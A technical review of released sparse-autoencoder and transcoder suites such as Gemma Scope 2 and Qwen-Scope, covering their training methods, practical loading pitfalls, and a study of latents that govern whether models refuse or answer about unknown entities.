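| Type of network | Model sizes | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | All five | All | 16,384 and 262,144 | 10 and 100 |
| SAEs with more settings | All five | Four per model | 16,384 to 262,144; up to 1,048,576 for the residual stream | 10, 50 and 150 |
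| Transcoders | All five | All | 16,384 and 262,144 | 10 and 100 |
| Transcoders with more settings | All five | Four per model | 16,384 to 262,144 | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Weakly causal crosscoders | All five | Four per model, trained together | 65,536 to 1,048,576 | 50 and 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B | All, trained together | 262,144 and 524,288 | 50 and 150 |

The four selected layers lie 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. The five sizes have 18, 26, 34, 48 and 62 layers, or 188 altogether, so the first row of the table alone stands for

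188 layers × 3 sites × 2 widths × 2 sparsity levels × 2 versions = 4,512 SAEs

with about 628 million latents, although many of these probably overlap, as in Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

The coverage is less even than it appears in the table. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,144 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most work on individual latents, but these exist only at the four selected layers. At the other layers, researchers must choose between very sparse and fairly dense SAEs. The announcement also says that the team had by then made basic SAE research a lower priority.

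### A target for sparsity and a limit on frequent latents

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues chose a sparsity penalty λ and found out after training how many latents it left active. In Gemma Scope 2 the number is an input. For a target of L* active latents, Google DeepMind replaced the penalty λ‖f(x)‖₀ with

λ · (2/L*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

With a target of 50 active latents, the penalty is 4λ for 40 or 60 and 100λ for 100. Making an SAE sparser than the target therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, whereas the old penalty fell with every latent that stayed off. The new form makes it easier to train hundreds of SAEs with the same L0 at every layer, which helps researchers compare layers.

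According to the technical paper, the factor 2/L* makes the penalty push on the latents about as strongly as the linear penalty does when twice the target number are active. But the slope of the printed formula is 4λ(‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)/L*, which is 4λ at that point, while the linear penalty's slope is λ. The two slopes match at 1.25 times the target. This discrepancy changes how strongly a given λ acts but not the target itself.

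An SAE can meet a target of 50 active latents per token and still have some that fire on almost every token. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (McGrath et al., 2024) used the older ReLU design because TopK and JumpReLU SAEs seemed to have some latents that fired very often, and the team did not want to delay its product to investigate.

For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind kept JumpReLU and added a second penalty on latents that fire often. A latent's frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires, and L0 is the sum of these frequencies over all latents. The method for estimating how L0 changes with a threshold therefore also works for a single latent's frequency, so training can raise the threshold of a latent that fires too often. With an aggressive version of this penalty, no latent in the residual-stream SAEs fired on more than 10% of tokens in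 a test on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

The argument for removing dense latents is that they are harder to interpret. In an automated test on Gemma 3 1B, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used the explanation to pick out the texts that activate it. Latents that activate often scored only slightly lower. Dense latents may carry real information, which has to move into other latents or into the reconstruction error when they are removed. The paper does not compare its SAEs with otherwise identical ones trained without the penalty, so it is unknown what is lost by removing dense latents.

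### Matryoshka training

The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent fires instead. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "snake" as (1, 1), because a snake is an animal with further properties. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs both latents to reconstruct "snake", while an SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) needs only one and so incurs a smaller penalty. In the second SAE, the "animal" latent doesn't fire on snakes, so a researcher who uses it to find texts about animals will miss those about snakes.

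Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. In its usual form, the researcher fixes several prefix lengths, the last of which is the whole dictionary, and adds up the errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. If the two dictionaries in the example have prefixes of one and two latents, and each active latent adds a penalty of λ, the losses on "snake" are as follows.

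| Directions | Active latents | Error, first latent only | Error, both latents | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2λ | 1 + 2λ |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | λ | 2 + λ |

The ordinary loss is always lower for the second dictionary, but the Matryoshka loss is lower for the first if λ is less than 1, because the "animal" latent has to fire on snakes when no "snake" latent is available.

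If this works in a real SAE, the general latents should come early in the dictionary and fire more often than later ones. Google DeepMind found that pattern in the residual-stream SAEs for the 1B base model, although the latents were not in strict order of frequency. The loss evidently shaped the dictionaries, but this result does not show how much absorption remains. Google DeepMind claims in its launch post that the technique "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* more cautiously refers to earlier evidence that Matryoshka training helps reduce absorption. The technical paper reports no absorption scores for the new suite and lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

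### Learning from conversations

Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope's SAEs for an instruction-tuned model on pretraining documents with chat markers added. For the new suite, it took user prompts from the public OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M collections and had the corresponding Gemma 3 models write the replies. It initialized each instruction-tuned model's SAEs with the weights of the matching base-model SAEs, then trained them further on these conversations.

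Copying the weights speeds up training and makes the two SAEs easy to compare. A latent normally keeps its position in the dictionary, so a researcher can look up the same entry in both versions and see how it changed. The method works because most base-model latents carry over. It may be less suited to features that only the instruction-tuned model has, since an SAE of fixed width can represent these only by repurposing existing latents.

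Goodfire had trained its SAE for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LMSYS-Chat-1M from the start. An SAE trained on web text also yielded interesting latents, but they transferred less well to chat. McGrath and colleagues suspected that many features that control aspects of a reply, such as its style, are active on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web text lacks. Mixing chat data with web text gave a greater variety of latents, but more of them were dead or very rare, and McGrath and colleagues had the qualitative impression that they were less useful for steering. This may be because, with the same amount of training on more varied text, each latent is trained on fewer examples. Gemma Scope 2's two-stage method reduces this problem because the base-model SAE has already learned from a large amount of general text.

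Google DeepMind also gave a few SAEs and transcoders a short final stage of training on the model's predictions. Its loss is

(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Because the two can differ greatly in size, KL is multiplied by α to make them equal. β then sets their relative weight, from reconstruction only at β = 0 to equal weight at β = 1. This stage targets the gap between FVU and delta LM loss.

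### Networks that span several layers

Gemma Scope's transcoders raised the model's loss more than its MLP SAEs did. Gemma Scope 2 offers every transcoder in two versions, one ordinary and one with a skip connection, a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its predicted output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

Part of an MLP's behaviour may be close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder must use latents to imitate it. A skip transcoder handles that part with a linear map, W_skip, so its latents can describe the rest. Google DeepMind found that skip transcoders had a lower FVU than ordinary ones at the same L0, though some improvement was to be expected because W_skip adds parameters. The extra path does little harm to circuit analysis, because researchers can calculate exactly how influence passes through a linear map.

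Skip transcoders still treat each layer separately, which is a drawback if a model spreads some features over several layers, as He and colleagues had suggested. A crosscoder is a sparse network that learns from several sets of activations at once, in this case from four layers of one model. In Gemma Scope 2's weakly causal crosscoders, a latent reads from one layer j and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones:

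x̂ₖ = Σ_{j≤k} W_dec^{j→k} fⱼ(xⱼ) + bₖ

The restriction to j ≤ k stops the crosscoder from using a later layer to explain an earlier one, which would not reflect how the model computes. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to MLPs. Each latent reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the predicted outputs of that MLP and the ones after it.

The difficulty is size, because every pair of layers needs its own decoder matrix. A crosscoder on four layers needs 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 of them. A CLT for all 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B needs 351, and one for the 62 layers of the 27B model would need 1,953. This is presumably why Google DeepMind trained CLTs only for the two smallest models. Even for those, the team had to split the decoder weights across many chips and write code that skips inactive latents, so that computation grows roughly linearly with the number of layers rather than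 quadratically.

Google DeepMind trained most of the multi-layer networks with BatchTopK, which is like TopK but picks the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. The team then converted the networks to JumpReLU for release, much as He and colleagues had done with Llama Scope's TopK SAEs.

To save more time, Google DeepMind built the multi-layer networks from finished single-layer ones. The Matryoshka order should put the most important latents near the start of each dictionary, so the first attempt joined prefixes from every layer's SAE. This produced many duplicates, because SAEs at different layers often have latents for the same concept.

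The improved method selects latents starting from the earliest layer. For each latent it selects, it excludes the most similar latents at later layers. For example, if it selects a latent for French text from layer 7, it skips the French latent at layer 13, which leaves room for a different one. Similarity is the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction, which measures how strongly the first would activate the second. The joined network starts with far more active latents per token than it should end with, and training gradually lowers the target L0 over 50,000 steps.

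In a crosscoder that started this way, the decoder directions drifted during training but stayed fairly close to their initial values. Google DeepMind concludes that single-layer latents are good approximations to what the crosscoder needs. That may be right, but the directions could also have stayed close because training didn't move them far enough to reach better ones. A crosscoder trained from random weights would be a useful comparison.

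The main test of CLTs used attribution graphs, which trace how latents influenced one another and a particular predicted token. Google DeepMind built these graphs with CLTs and with single-layer transcoders, then counted how many latents were needed to account for a given share of the total influence on the prediction. The CLTs needed fewer latents, and skip connections reduced the number for both types. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier results, but the paper plots the comparison for only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the instruction-tuned 1B model.

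CLTs have a built-in advantage in this test because one CLT latent can replace a series of transcoder latents that repeat the same feature across layers. The resulting graph is easier to read but may leave out real steps. If the model computes something at layer 5 and uses it in a further step at layer 10, a CLT can attribute both results to a latent at layer 5. For the larger Gemma 3 models, researchers have to use single-layer transcoders. Neuronpedia added circuit tracing for Gemma 3 with version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer, an open library for generating attribution graphs.

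### Qwen-Scope

GMT8 Press (2026), a news site, reported the release of Qwen-Scope on 30 April 2026. The technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in May and describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models. Each group covers every layer of one model with SAEs of the same width and K.

| Model | Version | Layers | Width and K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Base | 28 | 32,768 with K = 50 or 100 |
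| Qwen3-8B | Base | 36 | 65,536 with K = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Base | 24 | 32,768 with K = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Base | 32 | 65,536 with K = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Instruction-tuned | 64 | 81,920 with K = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Base, mixture-of-experts | 48 | 32,768 with K = 50; 131,072 with K = 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Base, mixture-of-experts | 40 | 32,768 with K = 50; 131,072 with K = 100 |

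The seven models have 272 layers in total, so the suite contains 544 SAEs. Together they have about 37 million latents, slightly more than the main SAEs of the first Gemma Scope.

The last two models in the release are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token. Its residual stream has 2,048 entries, the same number as the 1.7B model's, and Deng and colleagues trained wider SAEs on it to pick up finer detail. The wider SAEs also have twice as many active latents (K), so a user cannot tell whether a difference between them and the narrower SAEs comes from width or from K. The SAEs read the residual stream after the experts have added their outputs to it, so they do not show which expert contributed what.

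Qwen-Scope has no SAEs for attention or MLP outputs and no transcoders. Researchers can see which latents are active after each layer but cannot separate the attention's contribution from the MLP's. This makes the suite less useful for circuit analysis than either of the 2024 suites. It was designed mainly for steering and for model development, such as choosing training data and evaluating benchmarks.

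Deng and colleagues followed the TopK method closely. They added Gao and colleagues' corrective loss term, with a weight of 1/32, and report almost no dead latents by the end of training. They trained the SAEs on Qwen's own pretraining data, which is not public. The released SAEs still use TopK, unlike those of Llama Scope. According to Qwen's model card, users of the wide Qwen3-30B-A3B SAEs should keep exactly 100 latents for each token.

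During training, Deng and colleagues also discarded activations with extremely large norms. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text. A few such tokens can dominate the loss because it uses squared errors. Removing them makes training more stable, but the SAEs are then not trained on these tokens and may score very poorly in tests that include them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests the reconstruction accuracy of several public suites, notes that the exact cutoff for Qwen-Scope is unspecified. Outsiders therefore have to choose their own cutoff, and their results may depend on it.

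At about the same time, a separate group at Alibaba trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes JumpReLU SAEs for all three sites at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, and for the residual stream at layers 0 to 8 of Qwen3-8B. These SAEs would fill much of the gap that Qwen-Scope leaves for those models, but in June 2026 the group had only promised to release the weights. Although the models are instruction-tuned, the group trained the SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, rather than on conversations.

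He, Wang and colleagues found that SAEs for the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved the model's performance better than those for attention outputs. By contrast, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope had both found the residual stream to be the worst site on delta LM loss. The discrepancy may come from differences between the models or from the paper's metric, which it describes as the extent to which the model's original performance "can be recovered". If recovery is measured relative to setting the activation to zero, attention SAEs are at a disadvantage because zeroing one attention output does little damage, so even a small remaining error is a large share of that damage.

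### Releases with narrower coverage

Most other groups release SAEs for one model or for a few of its layers. Neuronpedia lists an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B from EleutherAI. It was trained with Multi-TopK, a method from Gao and colleagues that uses more than one value of K so that the SAE remains accurate if a user later keeps more latents. OpenMOSS, the Fudan group behind Llama Scope, contributed Llama Scope R1, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write out long chains of reasoning using the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. Llama Scope covers the original Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers have SAEs for the network before and after this training.

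Goodfire prioritized model size over layer coverage. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) describes one SAE for each model, at layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model's 80 layers, with L0 values of 91 and 121 respectively. One SAE can be enough for steering, which needs only one good place to intervene, but not for circuit analysis. Goodfire has also released SAEs for DeepSeek R1 itself.

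McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) describe steering experiments in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. In their experience, steering works best with narrow, very sparse SAEs near the middle of a model, whereas detecting a concept probably works better with wide SAEs nearer the beginning or the end. A suite lets users choose an SAE for either purpose, while a team that releases only one SAE has to favour one of them.

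Individual researchers now supply many of the SAEs for newer models. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B, by Bartosz Cywinski for Olmo 3 32B, and by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It listed no third Gemma Scope for Gemma 4.

One person can cover every layer of a fairly large model by training on much less data. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE with 40,960 latents for each of the model's 64 layers. Each was trained on 110 million tokens of code, about a seventieth as many tokens as most Gemma Scope SAEs. Its author built the suite to choose features that would help train a small draft model, which speeds up the large one by guessing its next tokens. Because the SAEs were trained only on code, the suite is unlikely to help much in studying how Qwen3.8 handles conversation or history.

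### Open weights and access through an interface

A developer can publish an SAE's weights or offer access to the SAE on its own servers through a website or API. Goodfire has done both. In September 2024 it opened a chat interface to Llama-3-8B in which users could see the latents behind a reply and turn them up or down. In December it offered an API for Llama 3.3 70B, and in January 2025 it released the weights of the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

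With an API, users do not need hardware that can run a 70-billion-parameter model, but the developer decides which latents they can see. McGrath and colleagues removed about 30% of the latents from the Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% from the Llama 3.3 70B one, to keep users away from harmful content. These figures include dead latents, so users lost a smaller share of the working latents, though the post does not say how much smaller. Safety researchers could ask for the complete SAEs. The missing latents hardly matter for steering towards a pirate accent, but a study of how a model represents crime or violence would have lacked some of its most relevant material.

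Researchers can use the weights to calculate every latent's value on any text, measure the reconstruction error and compare the decoder directions. Developers can also build the SAEs into their own software. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page in the SAELens library documentation lists Qwen-Scope's SAEs for that model as ready to load.

By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. Researchers who downloaded the weights can still run the same SAE, but anyone repeating an experiment that ran only through the interface or API has to rely on a service Goodfire no longer supports.

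Open weights may still come with conditions. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 under CC-BY-4.0, which permits almost any use with attribution. Qwen-Scope has its own licence, and its model card forbids using the tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to produce harmful content. Users who break these rules automatically lose permission to use the SAEs, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean. The rules probably pose little risk to an academic group studying refusals, but a company that wants to steer a Qwen model in a product would have to consider whether its work counts as scientific research.

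## How does a researcher use a released dictionary, and which choices affect the result?

The original Gemma Scope demo used one SAE, which reads the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and has 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 71. Anyone can repeat the demo with a few lines of Python, and the steps are much the same for other SAEs in the suites.

### From a sentence to a tested latent

The usual way to load the SAE is with SAELens, an open-source Python library. The user gives it the name of the release, gemma-scope-2b-pt-res, and the SAE's path within that release, layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so the encoder and decoder matrices together contain

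2 × 2,304 × 16,384 = 75,497,472 weights

or about 302 megabytes at four bytes each. The biases and thresholds add only about 35,000 numbers.

The researcher then runs the model on a sentence, such as "Retrieved 4 May 2019 from the museum's website", and records the residual stream after layer 20. The SAELens *Usage Guide* has code for doing this with the library's own model wrapper or with other libraries. For each token, the encoder turns 2,304 activation entries into 16,384 latent values, of which about 71, or 0.4%, are above zero. A ten-word sentence therefore produces several hundred latent values above zero. Sorting them by size helps, but some of the strongest may have little to do with the sentence. In the residual-stream SAEs for the 9B model, Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fire extremely often, whatever the SAE's width. Comparing the results with those from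 a second sentence that has no date helps to filter out such latents.

Neuronpedia has a dashboard page for each latent, with labels and example texts that activate it. One label for latent 371 of the demo SAE is "Accessed/Retrieved dates from URLs". The examples come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would have only about five examples, and no example could show a dependence on text more than 128 tokens back.

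The examples show what activates a latent, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, the researcher changes the latent's value and compares the model's output before and after. If latent 371 really represents retrieval dates, setting it to zero might make a date less likely after "Retrieved", and raising it might produce dates in an unrelated sentence. For a latent with direction d, changing its value from a to a′ gives the new activation

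x′ = x̂ + (a′ − a)d + (x − x̂) = x + (a′ − a)d

SAELens has a setting that adds back the error term, x − x̂. Without it, the model runs on the reconstruction, and its output changes even if a′ equals a. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the model's loss for a similar SAE at layer 12 as 2.94 normally and 3.05 with the reconstruction. If a researcher omits the error term and compares the result with the original model, the measured difference includes the effect of the reconstruction as well as the effect of the latent.

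Lieberum and colleagues kept every decoder direction at length 1 during training, so raising any latent in an SAE by 50 moves the activation by a distance of 50. In *Norms of decoder weights*, sjgerstner checked the lengths for a selection of Gemma Scope's transcoders and found none that differed from 1 by more than 0.00000024. The same increase may have a much weaker effect at a layer where activations are longer.

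### How automatic labels are made and scored

Labelling 16,384 latents by hand would take too long, so language models write most of the labels. According to *Making LLMs Explainable*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, GPT-4o-mini labelled the demo's latents by looking for what each one's most activating tokens had in common. Neuronpedia lists the method and model behind each label. The "oai_token-act-pair" method evidently gives the labelling model tokens paired with the latent's activations. Another, "np_acts-logits-general", appears to include the tokens that the latent makes more likely to come next.

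A latent can have labels from several models and methods, and these labels don't always agree. The GPT-4o-mini label for latent 371 is "citations and references from documents", which fits the label about retrieval dates but is broader. For latent 4096, the GPT-4o-mini label on Neuronpedia is "nothing, as it did not activate for any content", while the labels from two Gemini models describe code.

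Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored a label by the correlation between a latent's real values and the values a model predicted from the label. Suppose the real values on four tokens are 0, 0, 9 and 3. A label that leads to predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 scores 0.94, while a vaguer one that leads to 0, 10, 10 and 10 scores 0.47. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would also score 0.94.

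Many labels have never been tested this way. On the pages for latents 371 and 2878, Neuronpedia marks all three labels "No Scores". A researcher can test such a label by writing new sentences, some that should activate the latent and some that should not.

### Choosing a layer, site and width

The best site depends on the purpose. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs for work on a particular behaviour, such as steering. For circuit analysis, it recommends transcoders with skip connections at every layer, and suggests that 16,384 latents may be better than 262,144 because the computation needed to trace circuits grows quickly with the number of latents.

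The same layer number can refer to different relative depths in different models. Layer 20 is about four fifths of the way through Gemma 2 2B but about halfway through Gemma 2 9B. There is no rule for finding the layer where a concept is clearest, so a careful researcher tries several.

A wider SAE reconstructs activations better, but it may split one general latent into several specific ones. A researcher looking for dates might find a single latent in a narrow SAE and separate ones for months and years in a wide one. Lieberum and colleagues considered it unclear whether this splitting helps or harms practical uses. To let others study the question, they trained SAEs of six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, at one middle layer of each of the two smaller models, with matching sparsity penalties across the widths.

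### The "canonical" level of sparsity

SAELens simplifies the choice among Gemma Scope's sparsity levels by designating one SAE for each layer, site and width as "canonical". Its usage guide loads canonical SAEs in most examples but does not define the term. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* defines the canonical SAE as the one whose average L0 is closest to 100. For example, Google's million-latent SAEs at layer 12 have L0 values that include 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207, so the one with an L0 of 107 is canonical. Google expected canonical SAEs to be "reasonably useful for most tasks".

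The L0 closest to 100 may still differ noticeably from 100. At layer 20, Neuronpedia's SAE with 16,384 latents has an L0 of 71, while the one with 65,536 latents has an L0 of 114. Comparing the two to study the effect of width also mixes in the effect of sparsity, because the wider SAE has 60% more active latents per token.

"Canonical" is a poor description of an SAE in a paper because it refers to an entry in SAELens's list. Google's model card links to the list as it stood on 22 October 2024, and Google has deleted folders named "canonical" from its own repository. The card also warns of small labelling errors and duplicate SAEs. The commit history on Hugging Face, which hosts the files, records the removal of SAEs that Google had trained with a different learning rate. To make an experiment repeatable, a researcher should give the SAE's full path, including the L0, and the repository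 version.

Gemma Scope 2 uses a simpler scheme that labels target L0 values "small", "medium" (the recommended 30 to 60) or "large". According to Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, each SAE has a configuration file that gives the exact value.

### Base SAEs on instruction-tuned models

Many researchers want to study a chat model but have only base-model SAEs for the layer they need. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a base-model SAE whose L0, the number of latents active on a token, was supposed to average 68. Excluding the first token, it averaged 105 and ranged from 56 to 155.

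A Google researcher replied that this was expected. Instruction-tuned models generally have longer activations, so more latents exceed their thresholds. To correct for this, Lieberum and colleagues tried shrinking the activations on Gemma 2 9B to the length of those the SAE was trained on. This lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy very slightly worse.

Delta LM loss can be misleading here if the test text consists of users' messages. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the chat model's activations with a base SAE's reconstruction sometimes improved the chat model's predictions of those messages. They attribute this to further training, which teaches the model to write good replies but not to stay good at predicting what users write. Measuring the loss on the model's own replies avoids this problem.

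### Faults that produce no error message

Some mistakes, such as using a release name that isn't in SAELens's list, stop the program at once with an error. Google's model card gives one group of Gemma Scope 2 SAEs a release name ending in "resid_post", while SAELens's guide gives the same group a name ending in "res". The mistakes below are harder to notice because the SAE still returns a list of latents.

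| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer or hook point | Plausible latents, but poor reconstruction | Compare the error at neighbouring layers |
| Missing normalisation | Far too many active latents | Compare L0 with the published value |
| Doubled normalisation | Too few active latents | Compare L0 with the published value |
| Start-of-text token included | Thousands of latents on the first token | Count active latents at each position |
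| Low precision | A few latents switch on or off | Repeat the run at 32 bits |

A hook point is the name a library gives to a place in the model where users can read activations. SAELens calls the demo SAE's hook point `blocks.20.hook_resid_post`, but other libraries use different names. Layers are counted from zero, so layer 20 is the twenty-first layer. The list of hidden states in Hugging Face's Transformers library starts with the token embeddings, so its entry 20 is the output of layer 19. Much of the residual stream stays the same from one layer to the next, so an SAE applied at the wrong layer can still produce latents that look sensible.

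A researcher using a transcoder has to get two positions right, its input and its output. For one transcoder at layer 8, Neuronpedia lists the input as blocks.8.ln2.hook_normalized, the vector after the normalisation step before the MLP. After some confusion among users, Google clarified on the card for *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* that the output is the MLP's output after a further normalisation step, which is the vector added to the residual stream. A user can check this vector by subtracting the residual stream before the MLP from the residual stream after it.

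**Normalisation.** In training, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the decoder bias as well as dividing each activation by a constant, C:

f(x) = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc(x/C − b_dec) + b_enc)

The released SAEs already account for dividing by C and subtracting b_dec (their encoder bias, for example, is C(b_enc − W_enc b_dec)), so users should supply the raw activation. Suppose C is 100 and a latent has a bias of zero, a threshold of 10 and an input of 60. The latent should fire, but if the user divides the activation by 100 again, the input falls to 0.6 and the latent stays off.

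The opposite mistake can occur with SAEs that still require scaled activations, because the user needs to know the scaling constant. According to a copy of the SAELens changelog at Safety CLI, which tracks Python packages, one change to the library saves this constant with an SAE during training.

The way the language model is loaded also affects the result. SAELens's wrapper is based on the TransformerLens library, which processes a model's weights by default. SAELens's developers warn that this may break an SAE and recommend loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing` instead. But the default processing also merges scaling factors, a step that Gemma Scope's transcoders rely on, so a researcher who follows the general advice for SAEs can get the wrong setup for transcoders.

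In ShayanShamsi's test, 5,245 latents were active on the start-of-text token, almost certainly because Gemma Scope's training data excluded such tokens. Including that position raises the average number of active latents per token (L0) from 105 to 167. Google did not mention the first token in its reply about longer activations. The token should stay in the prompt because the model is designed to receive it, but the researcher should leave its position out of averages and interventions. One of SAELens's examples skips the first position when calculating L0.

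Using bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Lieberum and colleagues tested, barely reduces performance on average, even with the language model in the same format, and halves the demo SAE to about 151 megabytes. Individual latents can still change. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so rounding may move a value across a nearby threshold. This matters mainly when a conclusion depends on whether one weakly active latent fired.

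A researcher can check most of the setup at once by reproducing a published loss. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the layer 12 SAE on Neuronpedia should raise the loss by about 0.11. Removing the activation raises it from 2.94 to 12.44. A rise of several units would suggest that the SAE was loaded incorrectly.

A smaller mismatch may arise when the test text differs from the SAEs' training text. Lieberum and colleagues found the smallest increases in loss on mathematics problems and the largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on English. Passage length can also matter. Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 Small dictionaries, trained on 128-token passages, performed much worse on longer ones.

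## What have researchers learned about models by using the suites?

A chat model asked about a basketball player who doesn't exist may refuse to answer or make up a birthplace. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma Scope and Llama Scope for latents that affect which response the model gives. Two of the four authors had helped build Gemma Scope, and the other two had tested it before its release.

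### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences about them, such as one giving a player's birthplace. They classed an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They used half of the entities to find latents, 10% to choose settings and 40% to test the results.

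They then ran the base models on prompts about these entities and recorded which residual-stream latents were active on the last token of each name, at every layer. A latent's score for unknown entities is

score = share of unknown entities on which it fires − share of known entities on which it fires

and its score for known entities is the reverse. A latent that fires on 80% of the unknown players and 10% of the known ones would score 0.7 for players. If it scored only 0.2 for songs, its overall score would be 0.2, because Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by their worst result across the four types of entity. A latent that merely detects obscure athletes therefore ranks low. They also excluded latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens.

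In the 2B model, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The most general latents, which work for all four entity types, were in the middle layers. The top "known" latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the top "unknown" latent fires on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", the film title "20 Angry Men" and "Wilson Brown", an invented player.

This search needed a suite because one SAE for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B comes to 26 + 42 + 32 = 100 SAEs. The later experiments on a latent needed only its direction, taken from a single SAE.

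A latent could get a high score just by tracking how predictable each token is, because the words in a famous name are easier to predict from one another. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a latent's activation and the probability of the token, so predictability accounts for less than half a percent of the variation.

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers steered the instruction-tuned models while asking 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. For comparison, they repeated the test with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" latent raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of entity. The "known" latent reduced refusals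 only slightly.

They also tried the opposite intervention, which prevents the model from using the "unknown" direction d at all. For every matrix that writes to the residual stream, they changed each row w to

w − (w · d) d

If d were (0, 1), for example, a row (3, 4) would become (3, 0). The changed model refused far less often. This shows that the model normally relies on the direction more convincingly than steering does, because steering pushes activations well outside their usual range. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream. The main experiment used strengths between 400 and 550. In one example about a real but little-known player, Leo Barnhorst, the 2B model invented a birthplace without steering, declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and began producing garbled text at 700.

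The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the "unknown" latent increased refusals, and removing its direction decreased them. The "known" latent, however, did not reduce refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts about the entity from there to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, head 5 in layer 18 extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors", while head 3 in layer 20 extracts "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" latent reduced this attention even for a known name, so the later heads had less access to the facts.

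The table shows the results of two tests of each model's top latents. One used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The other compared the latents' effect on attention with that of ten random latents.

| Model | "Known" latent fires on new songs | "Unknown" latent fires on new songs | "Known" latent raises attention more than random ones | "Unknown" latent lowers it more than random ones |
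|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
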